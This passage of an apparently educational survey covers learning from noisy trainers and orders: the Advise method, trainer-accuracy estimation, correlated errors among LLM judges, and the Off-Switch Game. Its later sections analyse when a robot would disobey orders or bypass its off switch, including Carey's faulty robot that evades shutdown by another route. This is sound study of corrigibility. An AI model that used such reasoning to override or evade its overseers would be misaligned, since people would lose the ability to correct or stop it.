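
This is Bayes' rule with even prior odds. If C is 0.8, each "right" label multiplies the odds by four and each "wrong" label divides them by four. A surplus of two "right" labels gives odds of 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%, and a surplus of one "wrong" label gives a probability of 20%. If C is 0.55, a surplus of two "right" labels raises the probability only to 60%.

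The learner multiplies these probabilities by its own action probabilities, which it has learned from rewards, and rescales the results. For example, a robot might give the left passage a 30% chance of being best and the right passage 70%. An instructor with C = 0.8 has twice labelled going left as correct and has never commented on going right. The formula gives the left passage about 94% and the unlabelled right passage 50%. The products are 0.28 for left and 0.35 for right, so the robot still slightly favours the right passage.

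In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that each state has exactly one best action, so that praise for one action counts against all the others:

$$\pi_F(s,a) \propto C^{\Delta(s,a)}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a} \Delta(s,j)}$$

Here the labels give left 94% and right 6%, and the robot ends up 87% in favour of left. With this version, the robot learns more from each label but is misled if both passages are equally good.

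### Simulated teachers in Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in two small video games. In Pac-Man, the learner has to eat two pellets on a 5 × 5 grid without meeting a ghost. In Frogger, it has to cross a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. They marked the best action in every state by hand, and a program used these marks to produce labels of any chosen accuracy and frequency. The table shows results over 300 games, scaled so that 0 is the score of the same learner without a teacher and 1 is the highest possible score.

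| Teacher | Pac-Man, Advise | Pac-Man, labels as reward | Frogger, Advise | Frogger, labels as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always correct | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Labels one action in ten, always correct | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Labels half the actions, 80% correct | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Labels every action, 55% correct | −0.01 | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

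With the worst teacher, Advise did about as well as learning without a teacher, while converting the labels into reward made performance considerably worse in Pac-Man. Another method, which switched between obeying the labels and following the learner's own estimates, fell to −2.87 in that game.

The comparison favours Advise, because Griffith and colleagues gave it the teacher's true accuracy, while the other methods kept settings tuned for a perfect teacher. They argue that knowing the accuracy would not have been enough to set the other methods' parameters, which also depend on the game. In a larger version of Frogger, with more than 33,000 states, Advise still sped up learning, but the other methods, with their old settings, made almost no difference.

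They also tried giving Advise the wrong accuracy when the true value was 80%. Assuming 55% made the labels nearly useless. Assuming 100% (C = 1) made the learner improve faster than the correct value did, which is surprising because overtrust did the most harm in RockSample. The likely reason is that the learner keeps returning to the same few states, and with C = 1 it follows whichever label it has received more often. With five labels for an action, each 80% accurate, the majority is right 94% of the time.

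The same setting is dangerous when there are few labels. After one mistaken "wrong" label, the learner gives the action zero probability, so it never takes the action again and never gets the label that would correct the mistake. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) describes a similar problem. If an expert makes enough mistakes, a learner that treats the expert as perfect becomes certain of a wrong answer and keeps losing reward however long it learns.

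### Human teachers and their silence

In 2015, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested the method with 26 volunteers, who watched recorded Pac-Man games and labelled the moves. A learner then played 1,000 games with the help of each person's labels, assuming C = 0.7. For comparison, a program labelled the same moves according to one strategy that always wins. The table shows the average score over the 1,000 games:

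| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program that knows one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could have done better" | 459 | 410 |

Cederborg and colleagues had expected the program to be a better teacher than the volunteers, but it was worse. This was probably because it marked good moves as wrong whenever they belonged to a different winning strategy, while the volunteers accepted several ways of winning.

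In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) found a similar result with a simulated table-cleaning robot. Their highest-scoring robot nearly always took the shorter of two routes to a clean table and had never visited some states on the longer one. A robot that had explored both routes equally scored lower but was a better teacher, since a beginner often ends up in states that an expert avoids. A trainer's own score is therefore a poor guide to the quality of their labels.

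The volunteers gave no label about 30% of the time. Telling them that the learner would take silence as approval made their labels less useful, by 42 points on the second board. The group given the opposite instruction also labelled its videos at that late stage and did almost as well as before, so practice or tiredness doesn't explain the drop.

How the learner interprets silence is a separate choice. With labels from people who had no instructions about silence, the learner did best when it counted every silence as "right". This worked better even with labels from people who had been told that silence meant "could have done better". But the recorded moves were better than random ones, and labelling every move "right" also worked better than labelling every move "wrong". The benefit may therefore come from the videos rather than from what people mean by silence. Counting silence as "right"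 could do harm if the recordings showed a bad player. The meaning of silence could also change during live training, since earlier research found that people stop praising a learner once it seems to have mastered the task.

### Estimating each trainer's accuracy

Griffith and Cederborg set C by hand and used one trainer at a time. To infer it, as the agents in Tag inferred λ, a reinforcement learner can compare the labels only with its own rough estimates. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, show that these can be enough. For each trainer, the learner does the following:

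1. It starts with an accuracy of 50% for the trainer's labels on a particular action.
2. It combines those labels with its own action probabilities to get P, the probability that the action is best.
3. It estimates the accuracy again. A "right" label counts as correct with probability P, and a "wrong" label with probability 1 − P.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimate settles.
5. It averages the estimates over the states it passes through, giving more weight to those where it has many labels and has learned large action values.

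Step 3 uses the formula

$$C = \frac{P\,h^{+} + (1-P)\,h^{-}}{h^{+} + h^{-}}$$

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels. Consider a robot at a junction with two passages that is 90% sure, from its rewards, that left is best. An instructor has labelled "left" as right three times and wrong once. In the first round, the labels carry no weight, so P is 0.9 and the estimate of the instructor's accuracy is (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) / 4 = 70%. The labels now count for something and raise P to 0.98, which raises the estimate to 74%, where it settles.

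With several trainers, the learner multiplies all their label probabilities together, computing each one with that trainer's own C. Yamagata and colleagues tested this in Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, whose accuracies ranged evenly from 20% to 90% and who each labelled a fifth of the actions. The learner's estimates of C all converged to the true values. It improved faster than a learner without trainers or one that assumed every trainer was 80% accurate.

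On average, these trainers were right only 55% of the time, no better than the teacher who was almost useless to Griffith's learner. Their labels became valuable because each one was linked to the trainer who gave it. Without that link, the learner could not have separated the good trainers from the bad.

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, improved the method to also track how uncertain each accuracy estimate is. When the true accuracy was known, using it directly still worked better than estimating it. They also had the learner ask the trainers to label the moves where it was least sure whether the action was best. The four simulated trainers were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time.

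One of their tests was insulin dosing for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The table shows how much of the time, over the whole of training, the patient's blood glucose was in the healthy range:

| Simulated patient | No labels | Labels on random moves | Labels on uncertain moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

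Choosing the moves also helped in mazes where the learner had to pass through particular gates, but it made almost no difference in a taxi game with many good routes. Erskine and colleagues suggest that the learner in the taxi game was often unsure which of several acceptable actions was best, so the labels often helped it choose only between actions that were about equally good. They did not test the method with real people, and their learner stores a separate value for every state and action, which is impractical for large tasks.

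### When a bad trainer is useful

In Yamagata and colleagues' tests, a trainer who was right 20% of the time helped almost exactly as much as one who was right 80% of the time. Because there are only two labels, a learner can reverse the labels from a trainer who is usually wrong, provided it has a good estimate of that trainer's accuracy. A trainer who is always wrong is then as useful as one who is always right, and the least useful trainer is right half the time. When the learner assumed 80% accuracy regardless of the truth, trainers with a very different accuracy severely harmed its learning.

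Reversal doesn't work when an advisor suggests one of many actions. If an advisor who is always wrong tells a robot with five actions to go west, the robot can rule out west but still has four actions to choose from. In RockSample(7,8), which has 13 actions, it would have 12 left. The exception is an advisor whose mistakes follow a pattern, such as the operator with the upside-down floor plan. The robot can correct for that, but it first has to learn which correct action each wrong suggestion corresponds to.

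### What anchors the estimates

The example with the instructor and the left passage depended on the robot's own opinion. If the robot had been 90% sure that left was the worse passage, it would have estimated the instructor's accuracy at about 26% from the same four labels. If it had been undecided, the estimate would have stayed at 50%, because a three-to-one split in the labels fits a good trainer praising a good action and a bad trainer praising a bad one equally well. Rewards break this tie, but slowly, because a new learner has seen few of them. A misleading early run of rewards could also make the learner distrust a good trainer for a while.

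Without rewards, there may be nothing to break the tie. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, study learners that have to infer the reward itself from trainers who compare pairs of recorded attempts. The probability that trainer k prefers attempt i to attempt j is

$$P_k(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha_k (R_i - R_j))}$$

R is the total reward that the learner infers for an attempt, and α is its trust in the trainer. Positive trust means the learner follows the trainer's preferences, zero means it ignores them, and negative trust means it reverses them. If every R and every α changes sign, the probabilities stay the same. Both sets of values therefore fit the comparisons equally well, and the learner cannot tell which set is correct, however many comparisons it gets.

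Hosseini and colleagues break the tie by starting with equal trust in every trainer and an inferred reward of zero, so the first step of learning is in effect a vote. With three reliable trainers and one who tended to prefer the worse attempt, the learner found the right reward in all 200 runs. With one reliable trainer and three bad ones, it found the opposite reward in all 200, trusting the bad trainers and reversing the good one's preferences.

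When most trainers are reliable, one who consistently gives the wrong answer can help the learner. In a simulated walking task with 500 comparisons, a learner with two reliable trainers, two random ones and one who reversed every answer scored 533. Replacing the reversed trainer with a third random one lowered the score to 263. The same swap lowered the score in three of the four pairs of groups that could be compared. A trainer who reverses only some answers is less useful, because the learner mostly ignores that trainer's answers.

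If the designer can't be sure that most trainers are reliable, the learner needs outside information, such as a reward or a few comparisons with known answers. For example, it can weight advisors by the reward that followed their past advice, a method discussed later with performance guarantees.

### Trainers who share their mistakes

How confident a robot should be when its trainers agree depends on both their accuracy and how independently they judge. Suppose two trainers are each right 80% of the time, and both call a move correct when the robot has no opinion of its own. If they judge independently, the chance that both are right is 0.64 and the chance that both are wrong is 0.04, so the robot should be about 94% confident that the move is correct. If the second trainer always copies the first, the robot should be 80% confident. If the second copies half the time and judges independently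 otherwise, it should be about 86% confident.

Advise would give 94% in all three cases, because it multiplies the trainers' probabilities as if their mistakes were unrelated. It makes the same error when one trainer labels the same move twice. Cederborg and colleagues note that someone who has misjudged an action once is more likely to misjudge it again.

Statisticians have known about this problem for decades. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) cites work from 1981 onwards on combining experts who share data or training. It has become more pressing because developers now often use language models to supply the labels from which other models learn. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

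$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. By the same calculation, ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the study's three sets of questions. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

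Better accuracy estimates helped little. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy gave 72.2%, and estimating their accuracy from the votes alone, with a method closely related to Yamagata's, gave 70.7%. A method that relies on agreement tends to treat a shared mistake as a sign of accuracy.

Stronger models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

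Using models from different companies may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but in Kohli's test the three most similar pairs were all of models from different developers. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, adding five weaker models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. Independence helps, but adding a weak judge can still make a panel less accurate.

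Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to measure both accuracy and shared mistakes. For the two instructors, 100 moves with known answers would be enough. Independent instructors would both be wrong on about four of them, whereas if one copied the other, both would be wrong on about 20.

### Starting from flawed advice

A learner can also take all its advice at the start and rely on later rewards to correct the mistakes. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, tested when this works. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write rules for simple grid worlds. In the hardest task where they tested damaged advice, the learner had to fetch a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box in the next room. It earned a reward only at the end, and without advice it learned almost nothing.

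Kadkol and Wong started the learner in two ways. In the first, it learned action values from successful runs of the rules, so it began by copying what they did. In the second, it learned only which situations tended to lead to success, and started with no preference among actions. In both cases, the rules chose a quarter of the learner's actions at first, and this share shrank during training.

To damage the advice, they replaced one or two of its skills with random actions:

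| Damaged skill | Score of the rules alone | Learner that started without copying |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key, or opening the door | about 0.88 | about 0.9 within 500,000 steps |
| Walking to the door | about 0.56 | about the same, after a short delay |
| Walking to the box | about 0.2 | about the same, but only near the end of training |
| Walking to the door and to the box | not given separately | levelled off at about 0.6 |

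In most of these cases, the learner recovered by learning from reward, and it ended up performing far better than the worst of the rules it started from. Random steps sometimes reach the box, and the learner can improve from each success.

Learners that began by copying the same damaged rules did much worse. They started well but fell to almost zero between 500,000 and a million steps. When one skill was damaged, they had recovered only to 0.4–0.7 after two million steps. New experience overwrote the copied behaviour before the learners found a replacement for the missing skill.

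Learning from reward did not correct advice that got the order of the steps wrong. Kadkol and Wong also wrote some bad rules by hand, which reacted only to the square directly ahead and didn't check whether the learner was carrying the key. In easier tasks, a learner that copied these rules caught up with learners given better rules. In the task with the box, it levelled off at about 0.1 because the rules rarely led to the box, which left the learner few rewards to learn from. Kadkol and Wong did not test these rules with the start that avoids copying, which might have helped.

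Their controlled damage was also mild, because it was random. Consistent bad advice can do harm even in an easy task. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" made learning much worse in a simple game without threats, where the learner did well on its own.

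## When a robot should disobey an order

The learners in the previous section could check their trainers' advice against rewards. Milli and colleagues study a robot that never sees a reward and must infer the operator's goal from orders. An order to take the longer of two passages, for example, suggests that the operator cares about something besides speed.

In their model, the supervision POMDP, the operator gives an order at every step and the robot then chooses what to do. The reward is a weighted sum of the features of the robot's action:

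$$R(s,a) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s,a)$$

Here φ lists the features, such as the minutes a passage saves and the strength of its roof, and θ lists the weights the operator gives them. The robot sees the features but not the weights. Milli and colleagues mostly analyse a simpler version with independent rounds, in which the robot's choice at one junction does not affect later junctions. The robot then does not need to plan ahead, and it receives the same orders whether or not it obeys them.

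They measure two things. Obedience is the probability that the robot carries out an order. The autonomy advantage is the extra reward that the robot expects compared with following the order:

$$\Delta_n = \mathbb{E}[R(s_n, a_n) - R(s_n, o_n)]$$

where oₙ is the order in round n and aₙ is what the robot does. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of exactly zero.

### How a robot can do better than the person it learns from

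Suppose every junction has a fast passage and a safe one. The operator cares most about either speed or safety, and orders the passage that fits this priority 80% of the time. The robot starts out considering both priorities equally likely. The first order is for the safe passage, which makes safety 80% likely to be the priority, so the robot obeys. Over the first five junctions, the operator orders the safe passage four times and the fast one once. The sixth order is for the fast passage. Counting that order, the robot has heard four for safety and two for speed. The odds are therefore 16 to 1 that safety is the priority, so the robot should disobey.

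The robot learned everything it knows about the goal from the operator, yet it now chooses correctly more often than the operator does. This is because all six orders reflect the same priority, while the operator's mistakes are independent and tend to cancel out. The robot would be wrong to disobey if the operator had switched priorities after the fifth round, but in the model, the priority is fixed.

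Milli and colleagues prove that the optimal robot does at least as well, in expectation, as one that always obeys. The optimal robot averages the weights it still considers possible and takes the action that scores best under that average. Because it can always follow the order, it disobeys only when it expects another action to do better.

They also prove that the optimal robot obeys every order only if the operator is perfectly rational. A perfectly rational operator's order is the best action under every set of weights that could have produced the orders so far, so it is also the best action under their average. If the operator sometimes makes mistakes, the robot's estimate of the weights eventually becomes accurate enough to detect them. From then on, the robot obeys only when the order is the best action, and its advantage over a robot that always obeys equals the reward that the operator's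 mistakes would have lost. Other methods of estimating the weights lead to the same result, provided their estimates converge to the true values.

A less reliable operator therefore leaves the robot more to gain, but also teaches it more slowly. If a wrong turn in the example loses 5 points:

| Operator's accuracy | Eventual gain per junction from disobeying | Orders needed, on average, to be 99% sure of the priority |
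|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.25 | 2 |
| 80% | 1 | 7 |
| 60% | 2 | 60 |

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions per round and ten features with random weights. The simulated person followed the noisy-rational model with a β of 2, which corresponds to λ = 0.5. The robot's advantage rose towards its maximum while its obedience fell. With less rational people, the advantage rose more slowly but ended up higher.

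### Getting the person's reliability wrong

The optimal robot's average often takes too long to compute in complex tasks, so Milli and colleagues also study a robot that uses maximum-likelihood estimation. This robot acts on the weights that make the orders so far most probable, without assuming beforehand that some weights are more likely than others.

This robot follows the first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best action, as long as the designer allows large enough weights. No robot that acts on an estimate of the weights can be more obedient to the first order, because such a robot follows an order only if its estimate makes that order the best action. The optimal robot, by contrast, may refuse a sensible first order because its prior outweighs the evidence.

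The two robots also differ when they misjudge how reliable the operator is. Suppose a robot starts out 90% sure that the operator cares most about speed, and the first order is for the safe passage. If the robot assumes that the operator is 80% accurate, its belief that the operator cares most about safety rises from 10% to 31%, and it disobeys. If it assumes 95%, that belief rises to 68%, and it obeys. A robot that uses maximum-likelihood estimation takes the safe passage in both cases.

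Milli and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of orders. In the noisy-rational model, the probability of an order depends only on the weights divided by β. A robot that assumes twice the true β will estimate weights that are twice as large, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. The same ambiguity makes λ impossible to identify from choices alone, but here it does no harm. A wrong β can change the optimal robot's ranking, because its prior treats some sizes of the weights as more likely than others.

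The proof assumes a constant level of noise, so the protection doesn't cover an operator who becomes careless as the day goes on, or one who gives consistently wrong orders because they have misread the floor plan.

### A feature the robot doesn't know about

A robot can also be wrong about which things a person might care about. Suppose the short passage at each junction saves 3 minutes, and each minute is worth 1 point. At one junction in four, the short passage runs under loose rubble that could fall on the survivor, and the operator counts this risk as a loss of 5 points. The short passage is then worth −2 points, and the long one is still worth 0. The operator picks the better passage 90% of the time.

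A robot that knows only about time hears orders for the short passage 70% of the time. It concludes, correctly, that the operator values speed, and then treats every order for the long passage as a slip. The table shows the average points per junction:

| | No rubble | Rubble | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that always obeys | 2.7 | −0.2 | 1.98 |
| Robot that knows only about time | 3 | −2 | 1.75 |
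| Robot that also knows about rubble | 3 | 0 | 2.25 |

The robot without the rubble feature obeys 70% of the orders, although 90% of them are right, and it would have done better to obey them all. More orders don't help, because they only increase its confidence that the operator values speed. If fewer than one junction in seven had rubble, the robot would still do better on average than if it obeyed every order, and its designer might never notice the problem.

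In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked features that people care about were also less obedient than they should have been, and some did worse than robots that obeyed every order. Superfluous features made robots more obedient. For example, a robot that considers wall colour may at first take an order to use a grey passage as a sign that the operator likes grey, and obey when it would otherwise have refused. With enough orders, it learns that colour doesn't matter and gains the full advantage of autonomy. Designers who are unsure which features people care about should therefore include too many rather than too few.

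Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to notice that features are missing:

1. It obeys every order for the first ten rounds.
2. It takes each of these orders on its own, as if it were the first, and checks whether maximum-likelihood estimation would have led it to the same action.
3. If this fails for more than a small share of the orders, it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise it starts to act on its estimate.

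The test works because a robot whose model includes all the relevant features should be able to make sense of almost any single order. In the simulations, the test improved the performance of robots whose models were missing features and did not reduce the long-run performance of robots with complete models.

This test would not have helped the robot in the rubble example, though. With only two passages, the robot can explain any single order by supposing that the operator likes or dislikes speed. With ten passages of different lengths, it could explain an order to take the shortest or the longest, but not any of the other eight, so it would soon detect that its model was missing a feature. The test therefore needs many options and a fairly simple model.

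Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes another fault that the test misses. Suppose a programming error makes the robot treat "stop" and "slow down" as one action, which it always carries out by slowing down. Whenever the operator says "stop", the robot's model has predicted the order perfectly, so the robot passes the test but slows down instead of stopping.

### Whether a robot should leave its off switch alone

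An order to stop is a special case because the person may give it precisely when the robot's judgement has failed. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot that wants to help would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering one action but doesn't know the action's value to the person, U. It can bypass the switch and act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

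*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A software assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. It estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will say yes, and the booking will then be worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

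Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, because a rational person blocks only harmful actions. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U, the action's value to the person, could be either positive or negative. If the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person never makes a mistake. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

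For cases in between, they assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The benefit of waiting over the best alternative is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

In this formula, π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and π′ measures how steeply that probability rises with the action's value. A correction is a decision by the person that overrules the robot's best guess. The right-hand term is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random, and the left-hand term is what it gains because they aren't random. A robot with no preference (μ = 0) should wait for anyone who is even slightly more likely to approve a more valuable action, but a confident robot should wait only for someone fairly reliable.

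Designers shouldn't make the robot as uncertain as possible. In the simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more when it had more actions to choose from.

Later work extends the analysis to other kinds of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any robot belief and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when people are only partly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences, and even then it may not.

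### Reasons not to wait for the person

Neth shows that a small chance of human error can remove the reason to wait. Suppose the assistant thinks the hotel is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to Alice. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. But she might lie or deceive herself, or the assistant might mishear her. If the answer it acts on is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant should book without asking when ε is above about 1.2%.

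This may look like the behaviour that Milli and colleagues recommend, and Neth considers the reply that an assistant with an unreliable user should not always defer. Neth accepts that the assistant is acting rationally, and that its choice looks reasonable from the outside if its prior beliefs are reasonable. But the Off-Switch Game was attractive because designers find it so hard to specify what people want, and a correct prior about this is probably just as hard to specify. An assistant that is wrongly confident that people would accept an orange sky as a side effect of stopping climate change might go ahead without asking.

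Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening. An assistant that could hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself would never expect to do worse by listening than by ignoring her. But at an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel whatever she said.

Even perfect people can leave a robot with a reason not to wait, because the robot may know something that they don't. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has code for deleting some files. Only the assistant knows whether the code is of the old or the new type, and only the user knows which version of the operating system is running. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

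| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. Old code can do little damage, so asking would mainly lead the user to refuse code that would have worked.

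Garber and colleagues show that an assistant can always defer to a user who knows everything it knows. If the user still lacks some of the assistant's information, telling them more sometimes makes it optimal for the assistant to defer less. Their model covers a single decision, with a rational user and no penalty for asking.

A robot may also infer too little from what a person does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing four blocks to build one of two shapes. Only the person knows which shape is the goal. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person places the next one. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order.

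Suppose the person wants shape A, but the robot thinks this is only 25% likely. The person puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that people place blocks as though they were building alone, so it expects this move every time from someone who wants A and half the time from someone who wants B. Its belief in A rises to only 40%, so it puts the last block on top and completes B. Putting a block on top would not have helped the person, since shape A has no block there. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, no move by the person can correct it.

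Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot treat the move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted B could have shown this by putting a block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. The robot then builds the right shape whatever it believed at first, and the person loses nothing by signalling. This requires the person and the robot to settle on the same meaning for each move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot is easier to steer even when its assumptions about the person are inaccurate, but their evidence comes from calculations, not trials with people.

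### When the error is in the robot itself

Carey's main objection concerns errors in the robot's own code. The Off-Switch Game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 points or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one robot out of ten, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the robot counts the −50 as +54.

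A faulty robot expects at least 2 points from the risky action whatever the person wants, so no order will stop it. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the risky action is harmful, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. Since no outcome is worth more than 2 points, the person would be better off without the robot. An off switch doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to respond to it, because the faulty robot would ignore it.

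Carey then considers a robot whose code forces it to shut down when a person presses a switch. The person orders the safe action and presses the switch if the robot heads for the risky one. This earns 1 point from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome by a route where the switch doesn't work, it will.

Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this. If the reward is large, even a working robot will shut down and do nothing useful. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would otherwise have earned, even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch will lead the robot to avoid it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out the requirements for a solution: the robot must allow a shutdown, must not cause one, and must still do its job well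 the rest of the time.

The earlier proofs don't apply to Carey's robot because they assume that the robot's beliefs are correct, given what it has seen. The faulty robot learns from orders, but the truth isn't among the possibilities it considers. It has the same problem as the robot that knew nothing about rubble, but its loss is much larger.

One could reply that the robot needs a broader model. If its model had allowed for the risky action being harmful, the robot could have learned this from its orders, much as superfluous features kept the simulated robots obedient. Carey answers that no robot can reason about every possible world and goal, so designers will have to take shortcuts, and each one could introduce a mistake.

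Another reply is that any method fails if its programmers make certain mistakes. Carey accepts that some part of the system has to work, but wants that part to be small. Carey proposes a simple shutdown module that programmers can verify rigorously and that overrides everything else. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within the CIRL framework, but doesn't present one.

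### Estimated or fixed deference

A robot that defers according to its estimates can ignore the toddler and correct the tired operator, but it can also stop deferring as it learns. In the Off-Switch Game, the robot's incentive to wait disappears as it becomes certain of what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. This may do little harm if the robot's model of people is right, because it will end up pursuing what they want, but a wrong model will leave it confident in its mistakes after people have lost the ability to stop it.

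Fixed deference avoids this, because it doesn't depend on what the robot believes about people's wishes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single reward with five separate scores. In strict order of priority, they are for deferring, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. No amount of success at the task can therefore make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that such a robot defers in a version of the Off-Switch Game where the person and the robot have different information, and extends the guarantee to longer tasks and to scores learned with small errors. *The Oversight Game* (2025) doesn't rely on uncertainty about preferences either, and studies when a person with limited attention should step in.

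The disadvantage of fixed deference is that the robot also obeys mistaken orders. How much this matters compared with the risk of a faulty model depends on the stakes. In the rubble example, a robot that acts on its own estimate gains about 0.28 points per junction if its model is complete and loses about 0.23 if the rubble feature is missing. Disobeying is then worthwhile on average unless the chance of a missing feature is above 55%. If a faulty model led to a loss of 50 points instead, as in Carey's example, the threshold would be about 0.5%. The designer has to judge the chance of a faulty model in advance, because the robot can't reliably estimate it using that same model.

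This suggests that a robot's freedom to disobey an order should depend on how much harm disobeying could do. If the operator sends the robot left and it goes right, this usually wastes a few minutes, so the robot can weigh the order against its own estimate of the best action. If it ignores an order to stop, the damage may have no limit, while an unnecessary stop usually just causes a delay, so a fixed rule of obeying looks better for stop orders. Milli and colleagues reach a similar compromise, arguing that robots should err on the side of obedience while their models are poor but eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders.

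Stopping isn't always safe, however. A robot that is holding up a beam shouldn't let go because someone says "stop", so its designer has to specify a safe way to stop. Aircraft can't stop in flight, so aviation uses fixed rules about which instruction takes precedence.

A fixed rule also has to specify whose orders count. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions, including malicious ones. According to the paper, building a corrigible agent while still guarding against misuse is an unsolved problem. A car that must stop for its owner but not for the toddler in the back seat has to tell the two apart, and that check has to be as dependable as the switch itself.

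## Guarantees that hold when the advice is bad

Most of the agents so far relied on a model of their advisor, and a wrong model could leave them worse off than if they had simply obeyed or ignored the advice. Without such a model, an agent whose advisors may be excellent, random or hostile can still guarantee a result not much worse than a stated benchmark. The shortfall from that benchmark is called regret. The agent can't guarantee a good result, because all its advisors may be useless.

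### Competing with the best advisor

Suppose the search robot carries out many separate searches, each in a new building with five entrances. For each search, ten operators each recommend an entrance. The robot earns 1 point if it finds a survivor within an hour and 0 otherwise. It never learns what it would have found through the other entrances.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues introduced an algorithm for this kind of problem, EXP4, in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002). Every advisor starts with a weight of 1. In each round, EXP4 does the following:

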